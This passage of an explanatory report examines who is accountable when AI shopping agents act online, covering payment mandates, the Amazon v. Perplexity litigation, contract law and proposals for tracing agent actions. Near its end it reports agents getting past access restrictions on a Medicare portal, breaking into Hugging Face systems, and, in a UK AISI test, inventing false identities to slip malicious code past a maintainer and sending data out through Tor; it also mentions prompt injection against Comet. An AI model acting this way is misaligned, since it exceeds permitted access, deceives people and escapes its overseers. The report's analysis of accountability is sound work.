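The schemes do different things, and a merchant could combine them. Visa's signature would show the airline that a recognised service had sent an agent to buy something, but not what Mara had ruled out. The OpenAI–Stripe token would stop the airline charging more than the agreed amount, but that amount would be €292 if the agent had already accepted the insurance. Only AP2 and Verifiable Intent are designed to preserve the user's conditions so that others can check them. Aviv and colleagues cite a comparison by Hu and Rong, who found no protocol that fully secured both the authorisation and accountability for the final payment.

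### What is in use, and who pays for a mistake

A company that supported a protocol at its launch may not use it. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues found no complete public AP2 system, not even a prototype, and Google's own sample code covered only part of the specification. AP2 can also run within the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for how agents and shops exchange baskets and orders. In the version of UCP dated 25 August 2026, mandates apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform declare support, so an airline can accept agents through UCP without asking for a mandate.

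Other schemes have handled real purchases. OpenAI launched its checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025 for US customers buying from Etsy sellers. Mastercard took part in the live flight booking with Travelport.

None of this settles who pays for Mara's insurance. Card networks' fraud rules often let a merchant pass the loss from a stolen card to the bank if the merchant put the payment through the bank's identity check. Those rules fit Mara's case badly because nobody stole her card. She wanted a ticket, and her complaint is that her agent also bought insurance.

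AP2 is meant to support clear accountability, but it leaves liability rules to the payment networks. The specification explains how to verify the evidence by recalculating the hash of the basket, checking both mandates, and comparing each receipt with its corresponding mandate. It does not cover how long companies must keep these records, how they retrieve them, or how they settle a dispute. Under the OpenAI–Stripe protocol, the shop remains the seller of record, so it has to handle the customer's complaint.

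The mandate could still affect whom Mara blames. If it listed only a flight and the airline also sold her insurance, the airline ignored a rule it had to check. If it said only "up to €300", the airline, the wallet and the processor can all show that they followed it. Mara would then have to complain to the company that runs her agent, which received her instruction "no extras" but left it out of the mandate.

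## Who is responsible in law for what an agent does on a website?

If Mara complains to the company that runs her agent, it may reply that she chose to send the agent and should ask the airline for her €12. Her case raises three legal questions:

- May the agent enter the site?
- Is Mara bound by what it does there?
- Who pays if it causes harm?

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A shop that can't keep an agent out may still hold Mara to the purchase, and Mara may owe the shop the full price and still have a claim against the agent's operator. In the United States, whether the shop can keep the agent out depends mostly on anti-hacking statutes and the site's own terms, while whether Mara is bound by the purchase depends on contract law. Her claim against the operator depends on contracts and on tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. The leading case on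 AI agents, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, has mainly been about whether a site can keep an agent out.

### How Amazon and Perplexity came to court

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet that runs on the user's own computer. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant. The law firm Wilson Sonsini summarises how the appeals court understood it:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
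2. The Assistant analyses the page, using screenshots, and sends these to Perplexity's servers with the user's instructions.
3. The servers tell the Assistant what to do next on the page.
4. The Assistant does it in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Amazon therefore receives every request from the user's computer, although a model on Perplexity's servers picks the steps.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to send a User-Agent that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, according to another law firm, Ropes & Gray. Amazon's technical blocks failed. It then sent a letter on 31 October 2025 demanding that Perplexity stop, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, and sued on 4 November.

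Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon also cited security researchers who had used injected instructions to steal data through Comet. Perplexity replied that users' credentials stay on their own devices. It said Amazon's real objection was that agents "don't have eyeballs" for its adverts, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Perplexity's suspicion is reasonable, since Amazon earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, but it doesn't answer the security concerns.

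Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute of 1986. The statute applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtains information. The same wording defines a crime, but a company that sues must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon also sued under California's similar statute, the CDAFA.

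### The injunction of March 2026

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies during a lawsuit) against Perplexity. Customers had let Perplexity's Assistant into their accounts, but Amazon had not given permission. The judge found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission too, though she thought the question was close.

A 2016 ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, supported Chesney's decision. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing to use people's Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though those people had consented. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied the rule to AI agents before Chesney did.

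Chesney also ordered Perplexity to delete the Amazon data it had collected. She refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond in case the order turned out to be wrong, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. The Ninth Circuit put the ban on hold before it took effect, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

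### Why the Ninth Circuit decided that the user enters

On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. Chesney had focused on whether Amazon had authorised the access. The appeals judges first asked who had accessed Amazon's computers, and considered Perplexity, the Assistant and the user.

Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, and the judges held that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's computers. The Assistant could not be the one entering either, because "whoever" refers to people and companies. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool," the judges wrote, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). On this reasoning, the user is the one who enters Amazon's site, with the tool's help.

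Amazon had argued the reverse, comparing Perplexity's users to intermediaries between Perplexity and Amazon.com, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. It also argued that servers that direct the Assistant around a customer's account are not passive.

The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because that company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. They found the Assistant closer to a browser extension made by BrandTotal, which collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant does much more than the extension did, but neither maker's servers contacted the website.

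The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken in, its customers might have committed a crime by helping it, and the judges didn't want to expose people to prosecution for using an AI browser.

An injunction also requires a judge to weigh the harm to each side. Amazon claimed that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges thought this claim was weak and abstract. Amazon's security concerns did not convince them either. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

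This reading suits a statute about breaking into computers, but it is little help in determining who controls an agent. Mara decides she wants a flight, while a model on the operator's servers may choose every click, including the one that pays for the insurance. The judges only had to decide who enters the site, not who makes a choice like that.

### What the ruling leaves open for cloud agents

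The Ninth Circuit judges limited their ruling to access under the two hacking statutes, based on the evidence so far, and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the result might change if a company had greater control over its agent, or if its servers contacted the website directly.

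Cloud agents contact websites directly. Meta's agent Muse runs on a virtual machine with its own browser, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*. If Meta runs that machine, Amazon could argue that Meta's computer is visiting Amazon's store, as Power Ventures' systems visited Facebook.

Meta could answer that its users still give the instructions. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls a copyright case about Cablevision, whose customers recorded television programmes through a remote service. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. On that reasoning, Mara could be the one who enters a site even if her agent runs in a data centre. The comparison is imperfect because Cablevision's customers chose each programme, while Mara doesn't choose each click.

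Wilson Sonsini advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. Operators who do so will build more in-browser agents, which are the hardest for websites to detect. By contrast, a cloud operator that signs its requests helps to prove that its own system contacted the site. The ruling therefore gives operators another reason not to declare their agents, though the judges probably didn't intend this.

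### Can Amazon rely on its terms instead?

The judges added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which bind its customers. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that all of Amazon's stated reasons for blocking Muse are complaints about Meta, which is not a party to the shopper's agreement with Amazon.

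Amazon could close Mara's account or sue her for breaking the agreement, but it probably wouldn't want to sue thousands of its own customers. It could sue the operator for interfering with its contracts by getting customers to break them. It could also sue the operator for trespass to chattels, the harmful use of someone else's property, in this case a server. In California, that claim generally requires damage to the computer or to how it works, which a single purchase is unlikely to cause.

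An operator that accepted a site's terms itself is more exposed to liability. The data company hiQ won an early CFAA ruling over its scraping of public LinkedIn profiles, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray.

Goldman also asks what the August ruling means for users, since under it they are the ones who access the site. *Power Ventures* gives Mara some protection, because the court held that breaking a website's terms is not enough for liability under the CFAA. She would have less protection if Amazon wrote to her personally to withdraw her access and she then sent her agent back to the site.

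### What happened after August

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, and the Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September. Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Muse. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported that shoppers saw a message saying access by "an unauthorized AI agent" broke the conditions they had agreed to. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Amazon claimed that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something Perplexity had told the Ninth Circuit, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). This is only an allegation, but the August ruling depended on how those servers behave.

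Amazon's case against Perplexity continues, although some reports suggest it is over. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* says that a court dismissed it, but the Ninth Circuit had only lifted the injunction and sent the case back. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had cut parts of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If the mobile version sends its requests by a different route, the answer to who enters Amazon's site could also differ.

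### Is Mara bound by a purchase she ruled out?

Contract law has dealt with automated buying for much longer. Suppose a US airline had sold Mara the ticket under the law of a typical state. The relevant statutes would be the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, and the E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000.

Both define an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts "without review or action by an individual". Mara's agent easily fits this definition. Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. So Mara can't get out of the insurance just by showing that no human saw the box.

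The airline still has to attribute the agent's act to her. UETA attributes an electronic act to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments treat an electronic agent as its user's tool. E-SIGN protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". It leaves the test for attribution to other law.

If a human assistant had made an unauthorised purchase for Mara, the airline could generally hold her to it only when her own conduct had made the assistant appear authorised. American agency law doesn't treat a computer program as an agent, but a court might apply the same test anyway. It would probably count against Mara that she had let the software use her logged-in account and had given her instruction about extras only to the operator.

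UETA's drafters foresaw software that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They wrote in the comments that courts could adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if it appeared. They didn't say who should bear the loss when such software ignores an instruction.

### When can a buyer undo an error?

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo the effect of an error made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The rule was meant for slips such as ordering 100 books instead of 10. The buyer has to report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from the goods. A seller can't remove this right in its terms.

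Mara could report the insurance on the same day and give up the policy, but she would still have two problems. The first is that section 10 covers errors "made by the individual", and her software made this one. A court could treat a tool's error as its user's, which would be consistent with attributing the purchase to her, but the text doesn't clearly require this. The second is that the page gave the agent a chance to clear the box before paying.

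If section 10 doesn't help, the ordinary law of mistake applies. A buyer can sometimes get out of a contract because of her own mistake, for instance if the seller had reason to know of it, so the outcome may depend on what the airline knew or should have known. US rules on airline sales help Mara more directly. Since 2012, the Department of Transportation has barred airlines from adding optional services that customers must opt out of, much as EU law does. The Department enforces this rule, so Mara could file a complaint but couldn't sue under the rule herself.

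| What happened | Mara's likely position in the US |
|---|---|
| The airline had ticked the box, and her agent missed it | Good, because the airline broke the opt-in rule |
| The box was empty, and her agent ticked it | Weak, because the airline had no reason to suspect a mistake |
| Her agent ticked it, but a mandate sent to the airline ruled out extras | Much better, because the airline had reason to know |
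| The site took the order with no chance to review or correct it | Good if a court counts the agent's error as hers |

In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It is a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the party that uses the system, even if the result was unexpected.

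An optional article protects the user from some unexpected actions by the agent. The other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Mara might fail the first condition, since buyers know that sites preselect extras and that agents make mistakes. For the second, it would again help if her agent had told the airline what she had ruled out.

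### Who pays for the harm?

Even if Mara is bound to the airline, she may have a claim against the operator, which knew that she wanted no extras. Her service agreement is the obvious basis, but such agreements often exclude liability for the agent's mistakes. A negligence claim is difficult, because US courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when a contract already covers the relationship.

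The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software placed on the market from 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't cover an unwanted insurance policy. But Mara might have a claim if an agent controlling her heating system let her pipes freeze and burst.

Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mara would still have to prove that the operator did something wrong and that she is entitled to compensation for this kind of loss.

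A shop can suffer harm too, for example if an agent places thousands of false orders. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. So an agent's operator may have to pay for damage on a site even though, under the hacking statutes, only the user entered it. The shop could also pursue the user under its terms, and terms like Delta's try to settle the user's liability in advance.

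### Must an agent tell a website what it is?

Amazon complains that neither Comet nor Muse identifies itself. No general US or EU law requires them to, because most disclosure laws are meant to stop people from mistaking a machine for a human.

The EU's AI Act, for example, has since August 2026 required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty could apply if Mara's agent asked an employee in the airline's support chat for a refund, but not if it dealt only with the airline's web server, which isn't a person.

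California's bot law, in force since 2019, applies to companies as well as individuals. It bans using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. But the law defines a bot as an account whose actions come almost entirely from software, and whoever uses the bot must intend to deceive someone about the content of a communication. The law is therefore a poor fit for an agent that quietly books a flight through its user's own account.

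The federal BOTS Act of 2016 prohibits people from bypassing ticket sellers' security measures and purchase limits. It covers concerts and similar events, not flights, and it doesn't require disclosure that a bot is being used.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires a company that reads a customer's bank account online to identify itself to the bank in every session, and a company that starts payments to do so for every payment. In return, the bank can't insist on a contract with either company, and it needs an objective reason to discriminate against their requests. An AI service that logged in to Mara's bank for her could fall under these rules, but one that booked her flight would not.

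Otherwise, the duty usually comes from a site's terms. SC Media reports that Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their HTTP requests. Mara can agree to this condition, but only the operator can build an agent that meets it.

### Should a site be able to refuse a user's agent?

Amazon argues that services that buy from other businesses should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. Constantin quotes its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, comparing agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. Amazon can cite its own Buy for Me feature, which identifies itself on other brands' sites and lets them opt out. Requiring a site's consent also lets the site keep out agents it considers unsafe.

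The delivery comparison fits a company that offers a restaurant's menu to the public better than it fits a program that runs an errand for one customer. Amazon's position is harder to defend when the errand is cancelling a subscription. If a company makes customers click through six pages of offers before they can leave, an agent could do the clicking for them. The company would have a strong reason to refuse consent, and refusing would do more to keep those obstacles in place than to protect the company's security.

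Civil-liberties groups see the agent as the user's tool. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued this in a brief with Mozilla and others, and welcomed the ruling because "users operate the tool, not Perplexity". The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. People don't normally need a site's permission to choose a browser, and a right to refuse agents could easily extend to ad blockers.

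Goldman's example of RMG shows the difficulty with this view. As he understands the 2007 case, RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce tickets, and it routed their requests through many network addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG even though the brokers operated the tool. A company that helps its users get past a site's defences does more than supply a tool, and Goldman warns that courts have no clear line for when it becomes responsible itself.

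One compromise is that an agent inherits its user's access and no more. This works well for deciding which records the agent can open. But suppose a doctor asks an agent to summarise a patient's file. She is allowed to read the file, but she may not be allowed to send it to an outside company, and an agent like Comet's Assistant sends screenshots to its operator. The principle also does not settle the main dispute. If the airline's terms allow only Mara herself to use her account, Amazon's supporters could say that her agent has no access to inherit.

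These gaps are the best argument for new rules on delegated access. Ropes & Gray report growing interest in laws that would address AI agents directly. The EU's payment rules suggest a possible arrangement in which the user has a right to send an agent, the agent has to identify itself, and the site can't penalize it for doing so. Agents would then have much less reason to hide their identity.

Banking rules also require licences and supervision, which would be a heavy burden for a student running an open-source agent on a laptop. A new law would also need to define "agent" carefully. Chesney's injunction covered software in Comet that could "autonomously or semi-autonomously perform actions" on other companies' sites for a user. A general law with that wording might also cover a password manager that fills in a login form, or the voice-control software that a disabled customer uses to book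 a flight.

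## Can an action be traced to a responsible person afterwards?

Mara has little chance of recovering her €12 unless she can show whether the airline, the operator or she made the mistake. Flanagan thinks liability may be the most compelling reason to identify an agent. One of her examples is an agent that buys something its user told it not to.

### From the request back to the instruction

An investigator might start with one line in an airline's log showing that somebody ordered a flight and insurance at 14:03. To explain the order, she has to find out which copy of an agent sent it, who operated that copy, whom it acted for, and what that person had asked for.

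| Link | Who holds the record | Why it may be missing | Why the holder may withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | The airline, or the company that handles its traffic | The log kept the order but not the signature | It may show that the airline ticked the box |
| The running copy of the agent | The operator | The copy ran for two minutes and nobody saved its steps | It may show the agent's mistake |
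| The operator | The cloud company or domain registrar it used | The operator gave a false name | These companies promise their customers confidentiality |
| The principal | The operator's customer records and the airline's login records | Several people share the account | Privacy law limits what the companies may disclose |
| The instruction | The operator's chat history, and perhaps Mara's own copy | Mara or the operator deleted the chat | It may show that the agent ignored a clear request |

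The airline and the operator hold most of the useful records, and each has a reason to withhold any that show its own mistake. A court could order them to produce their logs, but few people would sue over €12. In the EU, Mara can ask each company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, and the company normally has a month to answer. Her request to the operator might get her the chat in which she ruled out extras, if the operator still has it.

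The investigator also has to match the website's records to the operator's. Suppose the operator had 40 copies of its agent on the airline's site at 14:03. The airline's log contains a time and the operator's name, which fit all 40. An order number would identify the right copy if the agent saved the confirmation page. A failed login or an abandoned search produces no order number, so the investigator could only compare times recorded by two different clocks.

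If the agent ran in Mara's own browser, an investigator would find nothing in the airline's log to suggest that an agent was involved. Mara would have to tell the airline about it herself, and the airline might suspect her of inventing an excuse.

### Accurate records that don't identify the principal

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts agent deployments by how much common governance the agents share. A company can control every agent in an internal deployment, but the open internet has no central authority, and agents there can fail together in ways that no single organisation's controls can address. Reid and colleagues count agent identity standards among the infrastructure still missing.

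Without such standards, a log can be completely accurate and still not identify a principal. This happens when people share credentials, when one agent serves several people, or when an identity system does not link an agent to anyone.

When several people or programs share credentials, the log identifies the account but not which of them used it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* warns that shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens make attribution difficult. Consumers create the same problem when they give an agent their password. In August 2026, NIST listed this practice among the problems it was seeing, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). In Biometric Update's report on an Indicio webinar, the company's Trevor Butterworth compares a lent login to a hotel room key,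 because the hotel knows that the key opened the door but not who was holding it.

Giving an agent its own key shows which agent acted, but not who gave the order if the agent works for several people. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026) retells Cloudflare's example of Ezra, a human assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one of them disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove which client authorised it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If another client uses her to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three.

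A household agent's notes may not show who is responsible for a purchase, because its users can give it conflicting instructions. If one spouse tells it "no extras" and the other tells it to make sure they are insured, buying insurance follows one instruction and breaks the other. The operator would need to record each person's instructions separately and have a rule for whose instruction applies to which purchase.

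Decentralised identifiers and workload identifiers can also identify an agent reliably without linking it to a responsible person. An airline could use either to recognise a returning agent without learning who is accountable for it.

### Stolen keys, home-run agents and throwaway domains

A thief who steals an operator's private key can sign requests that appear to come from that operator. The operator may have a log showing that none of its agents was running at 14:03, but it wrote the log itself and could have removed an entry. The airline would have more reason to believe the log if an outside party had held a copy since before the dispute.

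If Mara runs an open-source agent on her own laptop, she is both operator and principal. That leaves fewer parties to trace, but the only detailed record of what the agent did is on her laptop, where she can edit or delete it. The airline has her IP address, and her internet provider can link the address to whoever pays for the connection. The provider can't tell which member of the household started the agent, or whether it was a visitor using the Wi-Fi.

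When a fraudster signs from a throwaway domain and then abandons it, his signatures are still valid evidence that the same keyholder made every purchase, which helps an investigator group the cases. To find him, the investigator depends on the details he gave the registrar and how he paid, and both may lead to a stolen identity.

### An early proposal for identifiers

Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed a remedy for some of these problems in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), before agents were common on websites. They argued that investigators may not know whom to investigate when an AI system causes an incident, and that people may not know whom to contact to shut a system down. They suggested giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that those who deal with the instance could use to look up information about it. They compared this to aviation, where an identifier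 can refer to one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about others of its type.

States require aircraft to be on a register with an owner's name, and an unregistered airliner would have trouble landing anywhere. But no authority registers agents, and a website can serve one without detecting it. An identifier for Mara's agent would help her only if the agent presented it, the airline saved it, and somebody kept the records it referred to. Later proposals deal with these tasks separately, and AUDIT is the one that concentrates on the records.

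### How AUDIT would link the records

AUDIT stands for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives an example very similar to Mara's. A user asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. She ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel, and she has no way to find out which of the three agents was at fault.

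Under their design, dated 7 September 2026, no central observer watches the booking. Each party records its own part, using four types of record.

| Record | What it captures | In Mara's booking |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, answers, approvals and refusals | "At most €300, no extras" |
| Delegation | One party giving authority to another, with its limits | The assistant lets a checkout agent book |
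| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | Mara approves booking; the permission later expires |
| Action | A step that took effect on another system | The order for a flight and insurance |

All the records from one task carry the same trace identifier, and each can point to the event that led to it. The draft's sample action record, shortened and adapted to Mara's order, might look like this:

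```
{
  "event_id": "act-456",
  "trace_id": "trace-abc",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T14:03:00Z",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "agent-42" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "mara" },
  "action": { "operation": "book_flight", "insurance": true }
}
```

The investigator would collect every record marked `trace-abc` and follow `parent_id` back to `int-001`, the record of Mara's request. The investigator could then compare "no extras" with `"insurance": true`. This example adds the `insurance` field, and Kühlewind and Birkholz treat their own field names as placeholders. If the final format recorded only `book_flight`, the trail would omit the disputed insurance.

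The airline keeps its own record of the request as it arrived, so the investigator doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it sent. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat the agent as untrusted and the store that holds its records as only partly trusted. They prefer a store run by someone other than the agent's operator. Their draft also allows each agent to keep its own store and exchange records with the agents it deals with, which is easier to set up but requires more trust in the operators.

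### What attestations and receipts add

An attestation is a signed statement that accompanies a record. In the simplest form, the agent signs the statement itself. A stronger attestation includes evidence, checked by an outside service, of which software was running and how it was configured. This could help show that the operator's approved version, rather than an altered copy, placed Mara's order.

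A receipt comes from a transparency log, a list where entries can be added but not removed unnoticed. Once the log has issued a receipt for a record, nobody can credibly deny that the record existed at that time with that content. If the operator registered Mara's request at 14:00, it couldn't replace "no extras" with "extras are fine" after her complaint without the change showing.

Neither mechanism guarantees that a record is accurate. If the operator's software wrote down the wrong instruction at 14:00, the receipt would preserve the error. The early date still helps, because the operator faced no complaint at 14:00 and so had less reason to lie. If the log holds only a hash of the conversation, to protect Mara's privacy, someone also has to keep the conversation itself. Otherwise the investigator can prove that a record existed but can't read it.

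Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who collude in every role. It also can't make the model behave as the user wants. An airline that profits from its ticked box might never adopt AUDIT. Records from the agent's side would still exist, but no independent record would confirm them.

Agents that use ordinary logins are another difficulty. The engineer Kieran Sweeney (2026) asked an IETF mailing list for guidance on chains in which one step uses a cookie or an API key instead of OAuth. Mara's agent may well use her cookie. The September draft suggests that HTTP headers could carry the trace identifier, which would also work with a cookie, but the header alone wouldn't prove that she had allowed the purchase.

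### AUDIT's slow start at the IETF

The proposal doesn't yet have a working group. In May 2026, Kühlewind submitted *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a session to form one, with Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle as fellow proponents. Kühlewind argued that existing logs and authorization systems can't be combined well enough to show who started an action, under what authority, and how the permissions changed. The proposed charter included new standards for carrying audit information in web requests and tokens, and guidance on running such a system with privacy in mind.

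The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July 2026, according to the request's document history, which gives no reason. AUDIT did get a "birds of a feather" session at the November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF uses these sessions to find out whether a problem is clear enough and has enough support. The agenda excluded presentations of detailed solutions and set aside 30 minutes for discussing the scope and charter and another 10 for questions to the room. Flanagan lists the session among those that discussed agent identity but doesn't report what the participants decided. Even strong support there would not have created a working group, since the IETF's leadership has to approve a charter first. AUDIT is still a draft by two people, and developers can't count on other companies to support it.

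### Does a verified person solve the problem?

Several companies want to tie each agent to a person with a verified identity. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, first looks for automation on a customer's site and estimates the risk. When the risk is high, it can require a liveness test, usually a short face scan meant to tell a real person from a photo or a deepfake. Help Net Security's *Sumsub's AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity* repeats the company's claim that this links every action directly to the person responsible.

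That claim goes too far, because a face scan at 14:00 shows that Mara was present then, but not that she chose the insurance at 14:03 or even knew about it. Sumsub also has to detect the agent before it can ask for a scan, so it faces the same detection problem as everyone else.

Other identity companies describe the gap more frankly. At a conference in autumn 2026, iProov's Dominic Forrest discussed agents that can show a valid passkey even though nobody has verified what their users specifically intend. Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank assessed how well governments' existing identity systems would work for agents. According to Biometric Update's *World Bank, ITU*, she rated them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but only partly able to establish whom an agent is acting for. A way to confirm that a specific action is within the agent's authority is still "to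 be built".

Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID system for proving that someone is a unique human, published a more flexible framework called Trusted Agent Delegation on 5 November 2026. It combines several levels of user identification with reputation and ways to hold users accountable, so not every user would have to reveal who they are. This would help most with Ezra's problem. If the bank could tell her clients apart, even under pseudonyms, it could block the one who guesses passwords and keep serving the others. The framework is still a proposal, and its sponsors were only forming a working group in November.

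Identity verification is a good defence against a fraudster who wants to stay anonymous, but he could pay someone else to pass the check. An investigator would then trace the agent to a real person who had no control over it and probably no money to repay the victims.

The airline has Mara's name, passport details and card, so nobody doubts who she is. A stronger identity check would not show whether she, the operator or the airline caused the purchase, and it could make it easier to blame her by default. However, in a survey of 2,026 US adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON, 65% said they would hold the company behind the agent responsible for fraud.

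### The OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines met access restrictions on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got past them and opened files that weren't public. Services Australia, the responsible agency, didn't receive notice until 10 September, 84 days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

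Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) reports that the incident happened during testing, before the system reached customers. A government review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data.

No customer had asked for these files, and the usual chain leads back to a research task that didn't include opening restricted files. OpenAI is still accountable because it was running the agent for its own purposes, which made it both operator and principal. It decided what the agent could reach and how closely to watch it, and it was in the best position to save the agent's records. If a company could avoid responsibility by showing that it never requested the harmful step, it would be responsible for almost none of its agents' worst mistakes.

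The delay is harder to judge because the two dates don't show whether OpenAI discovered the access late or reported it late. Either way, the agency lost twelve weeks in which it could have examined its logs while they were fresh. If the agent's requests had been signed, the agency could have known on the first day which company to call, provided it had noticed the access.

Attribution was faster after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. The disclosure gave OpenAI a reason to search its records for a particular event.

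### False identities in a UK government test

In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created false identities to persuade one of the project's human maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to approve the code. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that can hide where traffic comes from. The team contained the incident within an hour, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

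The maintainer would have found it nearly impossible to trace the accounts to whoever was responsible. The names belonged to no real people, and a Tor network address wouldn't have led to AISI. Only the institute could connect the accounts to a test run, because it held the system's internal records. The incident shows how much attribution can depend on an operator that monitors its own agents and is willing to report what they did.

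AISI should answer to the maintainer first, since it started the test and set the boundaries that failed. The model's developer may share responsibility if the model was prone to deceive people, but the maintainer shouldn't have to work out how responsibility is divided before anyone helps him.

In this case, a rule that tied every agent to a verified person could identify the wrong one, such as an engineer who started the run but had not asked for any deception and was asleep when it happened. Infosecurity Magazine recommends that each agent have a named owner and a record of who approved it, which gives outsiders someone to contact. Naming an owner does not establish that the person is at fault, and the organisation should normally bear the responsibility for a test it authorised.

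### What Mara could prove about the €12

In Mara's case, the answer depends on which records the airline and the operator kept. Each row in the table covers one kind of evidence by itself.

| Evidence | What it could prove | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| A shared password | Someone with access to her account ordered the insurance | Whether that was Mara, a relative, her agent or a thief |
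| A signed request | Someone with the operator's key signed the request; the order itself only if the signature covered it | Which user the agent served, and what she wanted |
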